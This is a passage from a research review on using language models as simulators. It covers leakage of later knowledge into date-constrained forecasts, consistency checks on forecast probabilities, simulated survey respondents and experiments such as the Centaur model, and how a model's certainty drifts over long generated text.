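Success rates also depend heavily on the set-up. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the same questions and basic instruction as the original study, and also counted any change of answer as a success. GPT-4o succeeded on 57% of the questions about indirect effects, compared with 14% in the original study. Part of the difference may be because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all of their models answered correctly without the instruction. Because the rate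 varies so much between set-ups, it is weak evidence of how often a model would obey the date in ordinary use.

Comparisons within one set-up are more informative. GPT-4o succeeded 51% of the time under a stricter rule that requires the correct answer for the earlier date. When Asai and colleagues had it first restate its cutoff in one short sentence, the rate rose to 65%. When they added "Let's think step by step" instead, the rate fell to 25%. They suspect that free reasoning brings up later events the model is supposed to ignore. This seems inconsistent with the success of DeepSeek-R1 and o3. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that training a model to reason also teaches it to keep applying a condition, while merely asking GPT-4o to reason gives it more chances to bring up the later events.

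Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, after instructing it to observe a cutoff at the event's date or up to nine years earlier. Without the instruction, the model had dated every event correctly. With the plain instruction, it correctly answered "no" 72.0% of the time. Having it restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates raised this to 89.5%. Because "no" was always the right answer, a prompt that merely made the model more likely to deny that an event had occurred would also have raised the score. Ruling this out would require testing events from before the cutoff, where the right answer is "yes".

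### How much a forecast gains from later knowledge

A model told to ignore events after a certain date may leave them out of its written answer and still use them. This matters to people who test forecasting programs on past events to avoid waiting for outcomes. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest resolved after the latest. If the models had obeyed, they should have done about equally well on both groups.

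The experimenters used the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Without the instruction, the models did far better on the older questions. The instruction removed 48% of that advantage, leaving an average gap of 0.064 for the six standard models and 0.086 for the three reasoning models.

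The gap varied by subject. The instruction removed 91% of the advantage on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars receive so much coverage. The gap was hard to detect from the models' written reasoning. When the experimenters asked for reasoning along with the date limit, the gap remained, but more than 98% of the answers did not refer to anything after the cutoff.

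Li and colleagues checked whether the newer questions were harder by looking at early predictions by people on Metaculus, whose Brier scores were 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. That difference is much too small to account for the models' results. But the human scores don't reflect a difficulty that the instruction creates. A model that used no information from after January 2023 would be forecasting at most about 15 months ahead on the older questions and at least two years ahead on the newer ones, so some of the remaining gap could come from models that followed the instruction.

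Another comparison avoids this problem. Questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024 came before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although the two did about equally well on questions that were new to both. So DeepSeek was using knowledge it should have ignored, which may have been memory of the outcomes or greater knowledge of the weeks leading up to them.

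Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show how easily the effect of more recent knowledge can be mistaken for remembered outcomes. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's training cutoff, so the training data could not include the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of these questions, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score. Models have more information about the time close to their cutoff, and this information becomes outdated. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores and outcomes alone cannot separate this effect from remembered outcomes, no matter how many questions are used.

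A sudden jump in a model's error at its training cutoff is evidence of a leak, because background knowledge should fade gradually but memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. This method was tested on two copies of one model, both trained further on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's documents included the outcomes. It detected the leak planted in that copy. Among released models, it found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its cutoff of December 2025 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124), though that estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff. Tests of several other models showed no significant jump but could have missed leaks of 0.05 or more.

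A faint memory is enough to distort a forecast. Suppose that a model without any leak would give an event a 30% chance, and the event happens. Its Brier score is 0.7², or 0.49. If a trace of memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the score drops to 0.35², or about 0.12. Half the memory has removed three quarters of the error. In general, if a leak moves the honest forecast h a fraction w of the way to the outcome y, then

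improvement = (h − y)² · w(2 − w)

The first factor is large when the outcome was a surprise, so leaks help most on the questions where a good forecast would be most impressive. When Zhang and Stadie planted one document about each question, the score improved by about 0.01, and with 64 documents it improved by 0.063. The formula overestimated the benefit for the hardest questions, where the model made less use of what it had read.

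*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that date instructions fail because models cannot reliably date their own knowledge. It proposes having a separate program check the claims in a forecast and admit only those it can verify as old enough. *TEMPO* (2026) instead trains the model to respect the date, and measures success by the share of claims that cite later information. Li and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to distrust this measure on its own, because a forecast's probability can reflect later information even when the written reasoning, as in that experiment, cites none.

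### Models whose training text ends early

A model trained only on text from before a given date cannot leak later information. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve models from scratch on web text with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. The models rated 61,290 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares, and the researchers checked how well the ratings predicted the next day's return.

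When a model from the year before rated each headline, a rise of one standard deviation in the rating went with an extra return of 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percent). When the latest model rated all the headlines, including those from years covered by its training data, the figure was 33.0. The part of the latest model's ratings that differed from the year-before models' ratings predicted 26.4 basis points per standard deviation on its own, so the two sets of ratings disagreed mostly where the latest model had useful extra information.

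The later models were also slightly better on general language tests, which could explain a little of this. The size of the leak varies with the task. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025), which also tested dated models on stock returns, found that they performed comparably to leading models and called the bias modest. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which releases assistants with cutoffs as early as 1999, acknowledges that real cutoffs make the assistants weaker and presents their results as a cautious lower bound on what a model could do without a leak.

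Dated models also allow a direct test of accuracy on text from after the training period. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares the loss of several models, in bits per byte, on text from before and after their cutoffs. For Talkie-1930, a base model with 13 billion parameters trained on text up to 1930, the loss rises 41%, from 1.138 to 1.605. It rises 30% for a model with a 1913 cutoff and 42% for a Llama model with a 2023 cutoff. Prediction gets clearly worse but remains much better than random guessing, which would give a loss of 8 bits per byte. Part of the rise may have nothing to do with the cutoff, because later text could be harder to predict even for a model trained on it. Measuring that difference would require such a model.

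*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared models that have real training cutoffs with models prompted to answer as of an earlier date, using 866 questions based on English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question names a date and a setting, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. Models had to fill gaps in passages, supply facts, or write something that could have appeared in that setting.

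The two approaches did best on different measures. One measure was whether a model gives the authentic answer a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic ones. On gap-filling questions, Talkie-1930 did so 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a model of the same family and size trained on web text. A much larger modern model, with 72 billion parameters, did so 10.8% of the time, which can be worse than chance. This is probably because it gives modern phrasing a higher probability, and style strongly affects the probability of long answers.

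When the models had to write their own answers, the result reversed. GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra 71.4, on a scale where authentic passages average 90, while Talkie's assistant version scored 32.9. A classifier that estimates when a text was written dated GPT-6 Astra's passages about four years too late on average and Talkie's about thirteen years too late, even though Talkie's main training included no modern text. Talkie can evidently write in an old style without distinguishing the styles of different decades.

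Underwood and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 questions with the wrong settings. Its score on the writing tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so the model uses the stated date and setting. But the strongest models still exaggerate how different the past was. Their nineteenth-century characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and the women they write are too pious. Modern novelists make the same mistakes when they imitate the period, so the models may be copying modern pastiche, or they may be unable to do better.

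Prompting a strong modern model is therefore the better way, at present, to get one plausible answer in the voice of 1884. A real training cutoff helps more with estimating how common an opinion was in 1884, which requires the model's probabilities. Underwood and colleagues think no model they tested is good enough for that purpose yet.

### Probabilities that should agree

Many questions about an imagined or future situation have no answer that anyone can look up. A model's answers can still contradict one another, and this is easy to check. Suppose a model gives these forecasts:

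P(A) = 0.5, P(B | A) = 0.6, P(A and B) = 0.4

By the definition of conditional probability, P(A and B) should equal P(A) × P(B | A), which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, but the forecast was 0.4. At least one of the three forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. Lowering P(A and B) to 0.3, raising P(B | A) to 0.8, or raising P(A) to two thirds would make them consistent.

Anyone who took bets at these odds would be certain to lose money. A trader could sell the model two tickets, one for $0.40 that pays $1 if A and B both happen, and one for $0.30 that pays $0.60 if A doesn't happen. The trader could then buy a bet from the model for $0.60 that pays $1 if A and B both happen and returns the stake if A doesn't happen. The trader keeps the $0.10 difference because the payouts cancel in every outcome.

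*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) turns such rules into a set of tests. Writing F for the model's forecast, they include:

- a statement and its reverse: F(P) + F(not P) = 1;
- two wordings of the same question: F(P) = F(Q);
- a consequence: if P implies Q, then F(P) ≤ F(Q);
- "and" and "or": F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q).

An earlier paper, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), asks a model for the probability that anyone who has been frozen for more than a year will be revived or emulated before 2200, and then for the probability that no such person will be. The two probabilities should sum to 1, and the violation is the difference between their sum and 1. If a model answered 10% and 75%, the violation would be 0.15. Some of this could come from random variation between answers, so the experimenters ask each question several times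 and take the median.

The order of the evidence should not matter either. The probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of B times the probability of A given B. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives an extreme example with two words, where one order yields 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the other yields 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so no single distribution over pairs of words can produce both.

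An ordinary base model never contradicts itself in quite this way about text, because its next-token probabilities define a single distribution over whole texts. Contradictions arise when someone asks the model to fill a gap in a text or rewords a question. Each wording is a new prompt and can suggest a different source. People who write "Will nobody be revived before 2200?" may hold different opinions from people who write "Will anybody be revived before 2200?", so a perfect predictor of their answers could give two forecasts that do not add up to 1. This is a weaker excuse for an assistant that is supposed to state its own opinion, but the assistant may have failed to account for the "no" in "nobody".

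A violation therefore shows that the answers cannot all be true probabilities of the events, but not whether the model predicted text wrongly or predicted different sources. Passing the checks shows even less. A model that treated A and B as independent coin tosses would assign 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 to the forecasts above, and these would be consistent however poorly it modeled the subject.

*Chronologic* reports a related inconsistency between what a model writes and what it prefers. Underwood and colleagues took answers that had scored below half marks and had the same model choose between its own answer and the authentic one. The reasoning models chose the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time. Where they did, a lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the low-scoring answer, though recognising a good historical passage is also easier than writing one.

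### Which distributions a prompt can produce

All these tests take a prompt and look at the output. *Distribution Prompting* (Wang, Zhu and Shi, 2025) instead starts with a set of probabilities for the next token and searches for a prompt that makes a model output them. If no such prompt exists, the model cannot be right in any situation where those are the true probabilities.

There is a known reason to expect such gaps. A transformer condenses the whole prompt into a list of numbers h, usually a few thousand of them, and computes the probability of each token v from h and a fixed list w for that token:

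q(v) = exp(w_v · h) / Σ exp(w_u · h)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand numbers in h, the prompt cannot set every probability separately. Suppose, as an idealised case, that the lists for four words follow an exact analogy, so that "queen" minus "woman" equals "king" minus "man". Then for every prompt

q(queen) · q(man) = q(king) · q(woman)

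No prompt could give "queen" and "man" 45% each, because the product of their probabilities, about 0.2, would have to equal the product for the other two words, which is at most 0.0025 when they have 10% between them. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that when an ambiguous context allowed several words with different meanings, GPT-2 often failed to give the right candidates the highest probabilities.

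One study searched for prompts that would make a language model output a target probability distribution over its vocabulary. It tested four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Some searches used real tokens, while others allowed any numbers in place of the tokens' internal codes, which gives the search more freedom than a user has. The study measured failure as the divergence from the target to the closest output found. Targets that put almost all the probability on one token, or spread it almost evenly over the vocabulary, were fairly easy to match. Those in between were the hardest. Untrained networks showed the same pattern, so training on text cannot be its cause.

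Most of the hard targets were random, however, and there is no evidence that human writing ever requires them. Targets were easier to match when they came from a language model, even a different one, or when one token was much more probable than the rest, as often happens in real text. The search method may also have caused some of the failures, because its results depended on where it started and the standard prompts were only five tokens long. The study shows limits on what these procedures could elicit from small models, but it gives no example of a real sentence whose true next-word probabilities a model cannot match. The most likely examples are prompts with several very different probable sources, since their next word may have several unrelated candidates.

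## Comparisons of simulated people with real people

A prompt that describes a person leaves many next words plausible, because people who fit the same description give different answers. Researchers can ask real people a survey question and compare their answers with simulated ones. A simulation can match a group's average but be wrong about the individuals in it, or about how they would react if something changed. Most of the models in these comparisons are again assistants.

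### Surveys and interviews

The simplest method is to describe someone in a few words and ask a model to answer as that person. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) credits Argyle and colleagues with the idea of "silicon samples", sets of invented people whose demographics and political beliefs match a national sample. Several firms now sell such simulations.

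*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tests how much a simulation improves when the model knows more about the person. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a widely used attitude survey, took a personality test, played five economic games for money and did five experiments. Two weeks later, they answered the same questions again. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic assistant, to predict each person's answers. The researchers removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

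Giving the sample's most common answer to every survey question matched 59.3% of the participants' answers. The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between these two figures each simulation closed.

| Information about the person | Answers matched | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
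| A short self-description | 59.7% | 2% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |

A demographic description therefore added very little accuracy beyond guessing the most common answer to each question. This comparison is slightly unfair to the model, since finding the sample's most common answers requires surveying the sample. Guessing the most common answers from the 2022 national survey instead scored 56.3% on a somewhat smaller set of questions.

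An earlier version of the study reported that agents built from interviews scored 85%. *Identity from the Outside*, a 2026 paper on AI personality clones, explains that this score is the agents' accuracy divided by the participants' agreement with themselves. By the same measure, the interview agents in the current version score 87%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%.

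People's agreement with themselves is also not a true upper limit on a model's accuracy. Someone who has an 80% chance of answering "yes" each time, regardless of their earlier answers, will repeat their earlier answer only 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts "yes" for them will be right 80% of the time.

The interviews directly answered about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Much less than two hours of material was enough for most of the gain in accuracy. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

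The extra information also improved predictions of personality. The correlation between simulated and real traits rose from 0.73 with demographics to 0.86 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.95 for the participants' retest. The extra information did not help with the economic games, where no prompted simulation clearly beat predicting the average choice for everyone.

A conventional statistical method did about as well as Claude on the survey. Decision trees that used other people's answers to the same question, along with each participant's demographics and other answers, reached 72.6%. A smaller language model that the researchers fine-tuned on other participants' interviews and answers did best, at 75.2%. The advantage of prompting Claude is that it doesn't require other people's answers to the question, so it could be useful for questions that nobody has asked before.

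### Too little variety

If 60% of the people who fit a description would answer "yes" to a question, and the description doesn't show which ones, the best guess for each person is "yes". That guess is right 60% of the time but produces a simulated population in which everyone agrees. A simulation that answered "yes" at random 60% of the time would have the right variety but match individuals only 52% of the time. A lack of variety can therefore come from asking a model for its best guess, even if the model represents the true distribution accurately.

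Critics had reported several distortions in simulated samples, and Park and colleagues measured eight of them in the current version of their study. When the model worked from demographic descriptions, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 70% of that of the participants' answers. Adding interviews and survey answers raised this to 87%. The simulated people's attitudes also followed their political ideology too closely. The average correlation between ideology and other attitudes was 0.26 for the participants, 0.57 for the demographic simulations, and 0.38 for the simulations with the most information.

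Another comparison used a generic simulation, for which the model received no information about the person. The demographic simulations agreed with the generic one on 75% of answers and with the person they described on only 61%. Simulations that used interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic one on 64% of answers and with the person on 73%, so they did reflect the individuals they described.

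Newer models do not always give more varied answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, showed little compression when Park and colleagues gave it demographic descriptions.

A short description can also lead a model to add unstated traits. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) measured how consistently five open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, portrayed the characters assigned to them. The score runs from 0, when every output shows the same trait, to 1, when the outputs are evenly split. When the largest model was given only a character's occupation, its average score for whether the character was happy was 0.05. Happiness presumably varies much more among real pilots and nurses. The same model was far less consistent about these characters' politics, with a score of 0.74.

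A high correlation between human and simulated averages can hide a lack of variety in the simulated ratings. If people rate three acts at 1, 4 and 7 and a model rates them at 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, the correlation is perfect. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) describes an earlier study of moral judgments in which a model's averages correlated almost perfectly with people's but differed from them on most scenarios and covered a much narrower range. In the paper's own experiment, five models matched some of the human judgments but attributed kinder motives to people who disclosed information than human participants did.

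### Effects that come out too large

Many researchers want to use simulated people to predict the results of experiments. The best evidence that this can work comes from Hewitt and colleagues, whose results Gui and Toubia summarize. Across 70 nationally representative American studies, the effects that GPT-4 predicted correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. GPT-4 was therefore fairly good at ranking effects by size, but it systematically overestimated them. When Toubia and colleagues simulated eleven behavioural economics experiments, they replicated only about half of the effects.

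Park and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects, but with only five experiments, the usual 95% confidence interval for such a correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. The simulated effects were too large by a median factor of 8.2 in simulations based on demographics and 4.9 in those based on interviews and surveys. In one of the five experiments, the real effect was close to zero, but the demographic simulations produced a statistically significant one.

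They measured effects by Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. If simulated people are too alike, d is too large even when the difference between the averages is correct. But if the simulated spread were 70% of the real one, d would be only about 1.4 times its correct value. So the model must also have exaggerated the differences between averages, unless the spread was much narrower in the experiments than in the survey.

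The number of participants a study needs is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the effect size. If a simulation overestimates d by a factor of 4.9, a study planned from it will have about 1/24 of the participants it needs.

Models also reproduce interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, less reliably than simple effects. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions* cites a comparison of 156 experiments in psychology and management that found this. This is a serious weakness for simulations of unusual situations, which often combine several conditions that people rarely encounter together.

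### Reworded questions

A model may match human answers because its training data included the questions, or even the published results. In a 2023 study, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with human ratings, but the scenarios came from earlier psychology papers. Researchers can separate prediction from recall by using questions written after the model's training data ended.

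In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) came close to this by making small changes to 30 of those scenarios. For example, in a scenario where a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", they changed the reason to "to shave him". They asked 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models.

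| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | +0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 | +3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | +3.81 |

On average, the rewording moved the human ratings by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The ratings from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, moved by 1.18 points. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's fell from between 0.97 and 0.99 on the original scenarios to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones.

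The models' answers look like wrong predictions. A good predictor might take "shave" for a misprint of "shame" and answer the more common question, but the instructions told people and models alike that surprising words were not errors, and "rightfully convicted" is very unlikely to be a misprint. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise to similar strings of words and not to similar meanings. That is too strong for the two models whose ratings did move by more than a point, even though they didn't follow the human ratings closely. All four models are also old, and there does not seem to be a rerun on newer ones.

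*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites findings that a prompt's format can dramatically change a model's output, even when the meaning stays the same. If a researcher tries twenty formats and reports only the one that best matches human data, the match will look better than it would on a new question.

A more recent comparison is more favourable. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measured the total variation distance between the distributions of simulated and real survey answers. On questions it describes as new, the distance was 0.037 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.033 for Opus 5.5, so only about three or four in every hundred simulated respondents would have to change their answers to match the real distribution. But the questions may be new only to the system the paper introduces, and not to Claude. If Claude had seen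 the survey results, the low distances would partly reflect recall.

The same paper checked whether simulations got the direction of differences between groups right. Counting no difference as half right, the two Claude models scored 82.9% and 80.9%, only a little better than the 76.8% scored by a simple statistical model based on demographics.

### A price that changes the shop

A simulated experiment can also go wrong because the model correctly infers something from the prompt. Gui and Toubia asked 991 people whether they would buy each of 40 grocery products, at prices chosen at random between zero and twice the regular price. People were less likely to buy at higher prices. GPT-4o-mini's simulated customers were at first more likely to buy as the price rose, and became less likely to only at higher prices. This was true even without the price of zero, which a model might treat as suspicious.

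The researchers then gave the model a price and asked it to fill in other details of the shopping trip. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and a later expiry date. These details also vary with price in ordinary records, but the experiment is supposed to change only the price.

A made-up example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that a prompt about buying a bottle of water is equally likely to describe a supermarket or an airport kiosk. Supermarkets charge $1 nine times in ten and $4 otherwise, while kiosks charge $4 nine times in ten and $1 otherwise. Travellers have few alternatives, so they buy more often at either price:

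| Price | Bought in a supermarket | Bought at an airport |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 60% | 90% |
| $4 | 20% | 70% |

The higher price reduces sales in both places. An experimenter who set the price at random in equal numbers of supermarkets and kiosks would see sales fall from 75% to 45%.

A model that reads the price in a prompt uses it as evidence about the place. At $1, the chance that the customer is in a supermarket is 90%, so the predicted share of buyers is

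0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 90% = 63%

At $4, the chance of a supermarket is only 10%, and the prediction is

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 70% = 65%

The simulated experiment would show that raising the price from $1 to $4 slightly increases sales. Every probability in the calculation is correct, but the model has treated the price as an observation when the user meant it as an intervention. The model therefore infers a kind of shop the user did not intend, and it can make the same error about the season or the kind of buyer.

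Stating more of the circumstances in a prompt does not always make the simulation more accurate. When Gui and Toubia described the simulated customers' demographics, the results improved but were still wrong. When they then added a competing product's price to the prompt about Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often ignore competing prices, but a price that appears in a short prompt looks important. In another test, as Gui and Toubia increased the number of stated characteristics from 14 to 30, the error fell at first and then rose.

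Their remedy is to tell the model that the experimenter chose the price at random. Among the GPT models they tested, this reduced the average error by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average difference between the simulated and real shares of buyers fell from 0.532 to 0.397. Both errors are very large. Predicting that half the people would buy every product at every price would give an average error of at most 0.5.

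The new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers. Some of the improvement may come from the new role rather than from the information about the experiment.

Fine-tuning helped far more than either change. After training on the real answers for three groups of products, GPT-4o-mini had an error of 0.134 on a fourth group with the original prompt, and 0.113 when both training and testing used the prompt that explained the random prices. The explanation helped more when Gui and Toubia added misleading training data, a set of Amazon records that included only purchases. The error rose to 0.233 with the original prompt but only to 0.120 with the explanation. This is good evidence that stating where data came from can help a model use them correctly.

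### A model trained on psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) made the largest attempt to train a model on human choices, in *Centaur*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. In 159 of the 160 experiments, the resulting model, also called Centaur, predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than existing cognitive models did. A cognitive model is usually a short formula for how people decide in one kind of task. Even a critical paper, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, reports this result and calls the collection of experiments valuable.

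In these tests, Centaur predicted each choice from everything the participant had done so far. People often repeat their previous choice, which makes this easier. Suppose a participant chooses the left lever 55 times and then the right lever 45 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices. But if the rule is used to simulate the participant, with each choice based on the previous simulated one, it repeats the first choice and never switches to the right lever.

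Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested whether Centaur has this problem. In one game, one lever pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and these odds swap after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama without the extra training. But when Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept pulling the same lever to the end. Llama predicted less well but adapted more as it should. A standard learning formula, not people, generated the choices the models had to predict, so the result is only indirect evidence about how well Centaur simulates humans.

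Their second game used human data. People who have several choices left explore more than people who have only one, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur had trained on this game and predicted people's next choices about as well as a cognitive model did, but it did not explore more in this way when it played the game itself. The theory allows this gap between predicting behaviour and generating it.

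Other critics doubt that Centaur relies on the task at all. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* found that it beat cognitive models even without a description of the task, and did worse than them in other tasks when the record of earlier choices was missing. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur did best:

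- Without the instructions, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- With only the participant's choices left in the prompt, it beat them on two.
- With a false instruction to choose J every time, it again beat them on all four.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions. The second test supports the claim that much of its success comes from patterns in the choices alone. The third test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt still contained the earlier choices of a participant who had never seen the false instruction. After a few choices other than J, a good predictor should infer that this participant is not following the instruction and stop expecting J. All three changes made Centaur's predictions worse, so it did use the missing information.

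But a researcher simulating a new experiment has only the instructions and no record of choices, so Centaur's reliance on that record limits its usefulness there. Namazova and colleagues also found that, on a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, Centaur predicted people less well than a model built for the task.

Binz and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to these criticisms, and they did not respond when Live Science asked about Liu and Ding's results. Live Science's article, *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, points out that Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and did not address Centaur's success on people and situations it had not trained on. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects separately that Centaur would probably predict any sufficiently regular data, whether or not people produced them. If so, its accuracy is not much evidence about how people think,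 though a simulation could still be useful without explaining that.

Some researchers continue to use Centaur as a source of simulated participants. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes the simulated data as "often difficult to distinguish from human behavior". *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used 25 simulated participants in each of 50 experiments, developed theories from their choices, and tested the theories on 10 experiments with real people. It reports that such theories can generalise to humans. All the experiments involved choices between two options, in the text format of Centaur's training data, where one would expect Centaur to do best.

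### People who know or reason less

To simulate a beginner, a model has to leave out things it knows and make the mistakes a beginner would make. Models told to ignore events after a certain date often fail to leave out what they know, since their knowledge of those events can still affect their forecasts.

Centaur has a similar problem with human limits. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that, according to critics, it recalls too many digits in a memory test and gives reaction times faster than any human's. A language model can copy digits that are still in its prompt, so it must learn separately that a person would forget them. But Centaur also made more mistakes than people in the card-sorting test. These mistakes seem to come from its own limits rather than those of the person it was simulating.

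Many people don't reason very far ahead, and economic games can test whether a language model simulates this accurately. In one game, two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Someone who doesn't think about the other player asks for 20. Someone who expects the other to ask for 20 asks for 19, someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. In a good simulation, the share of players who stop at each step matches the share among real people. *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025) found that nearly all of the advanced methods tested failed to reproduce the distribution of human answers.

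The games that Park and colleagues used gave a similar result with a much newer model. On average, Claude's simulated players made choices closer to those that maximise earnings than real players did, and neither interviews nor survey answers corrected this. After fine-tuning, a smaller model no longer made this error, but its simulated players contributed too much to the group. An interview may show what people value without showing how they act when money is at stake.

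Post-training could be part of the cause, because it rewards models for good answers and pleasant behaviour. Reusens and colleagues found that their models had trouble staying in character as antagonistic or careless people, which they attribute to a bias towards socially desirable answers. A base model's training discourages bad answers less, since the training text includes a lot of writing by careless or mistaken people.

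A simulated student needs to make the mistakes that a real student's misconception would produce. Some students add fractions by adding the numerators and denominators separately, so that 1/2 + 1/3 becomes 2/5. A student who does this will also write that 1/4 + 1/5 is 2/9. If a simulated student answers 2/5 to the first question and then correctly answers 9/20 to the second, it may have a realistic score, but it does not have the misconception. A class of such students could match a real class's average score and still be useless to a teacher who wants to find out which explanation corrects the error.

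## How released models treat their own text, tests and assigned characters

Most of these simulated people gave one answer at a time. In a longer simulation, such as a whole lesson with a simulated student, the model also has to continue its own text.

By early 2023, two critics of the simulator account expected long rollouts to diverge from real text. In *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, Barnes predicted that models generating freely would leave their training distribution fairly quickly because errors would accumulate. She thought later models would probably be able to detect when text came from a language model, which might make them behave oddly, for example by imitating older models whose output had entered the training data. In *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, Greenblatt wrote that rollouts of more than a few thousand tokens would often stay easy to distinguish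 from real text until AI had transformed the world, though he was not confident of this.

### How certain a model stays over a rollout

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured one thing that could drift, the model's certainty about its next token. They used the entropy of its probabilities,

H = −Σ p(v) · ln p(v)

where the sum runs over all tokens v. It is zero when the model is certain and large when many tokens are about equally likely.

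The researchers had the base version of Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, continue 20 passages of web text at each of several temperatures. Temperature controls how the program samples tokens. At 1 it uses the model's probabilities as they are, and below 1 it favours the most likely tokens more strongly. As the text went on, the average entropy stayed roughly flat at temperature 1, fell at lower temperatures and rose at a high one.

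The surprise S of a token is its log loss. Suppose the model gives one word 90% and another 10%, so that its entropy is 0.33 nats. The first word has a surprise of 0.11 and the second 2.30. At temperature 1, the average surprise is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.33, and it always equals the entropy. A program that always picks the likelier word gets a surprise of 0.11 every time.

G. and Lindsey added single tokens of different probabilities to fixed texts and measured the entropy H′ afterwards. The results roughly followed a straight line:

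(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

On web text, β was near zero. At temperature 1, the first term averages out, so entropy tends neither to rise nor to fall. At a low temperature, the model keeps reading tokens that are less surprising than it predicted, and each one makes it slightly more certain of the next.

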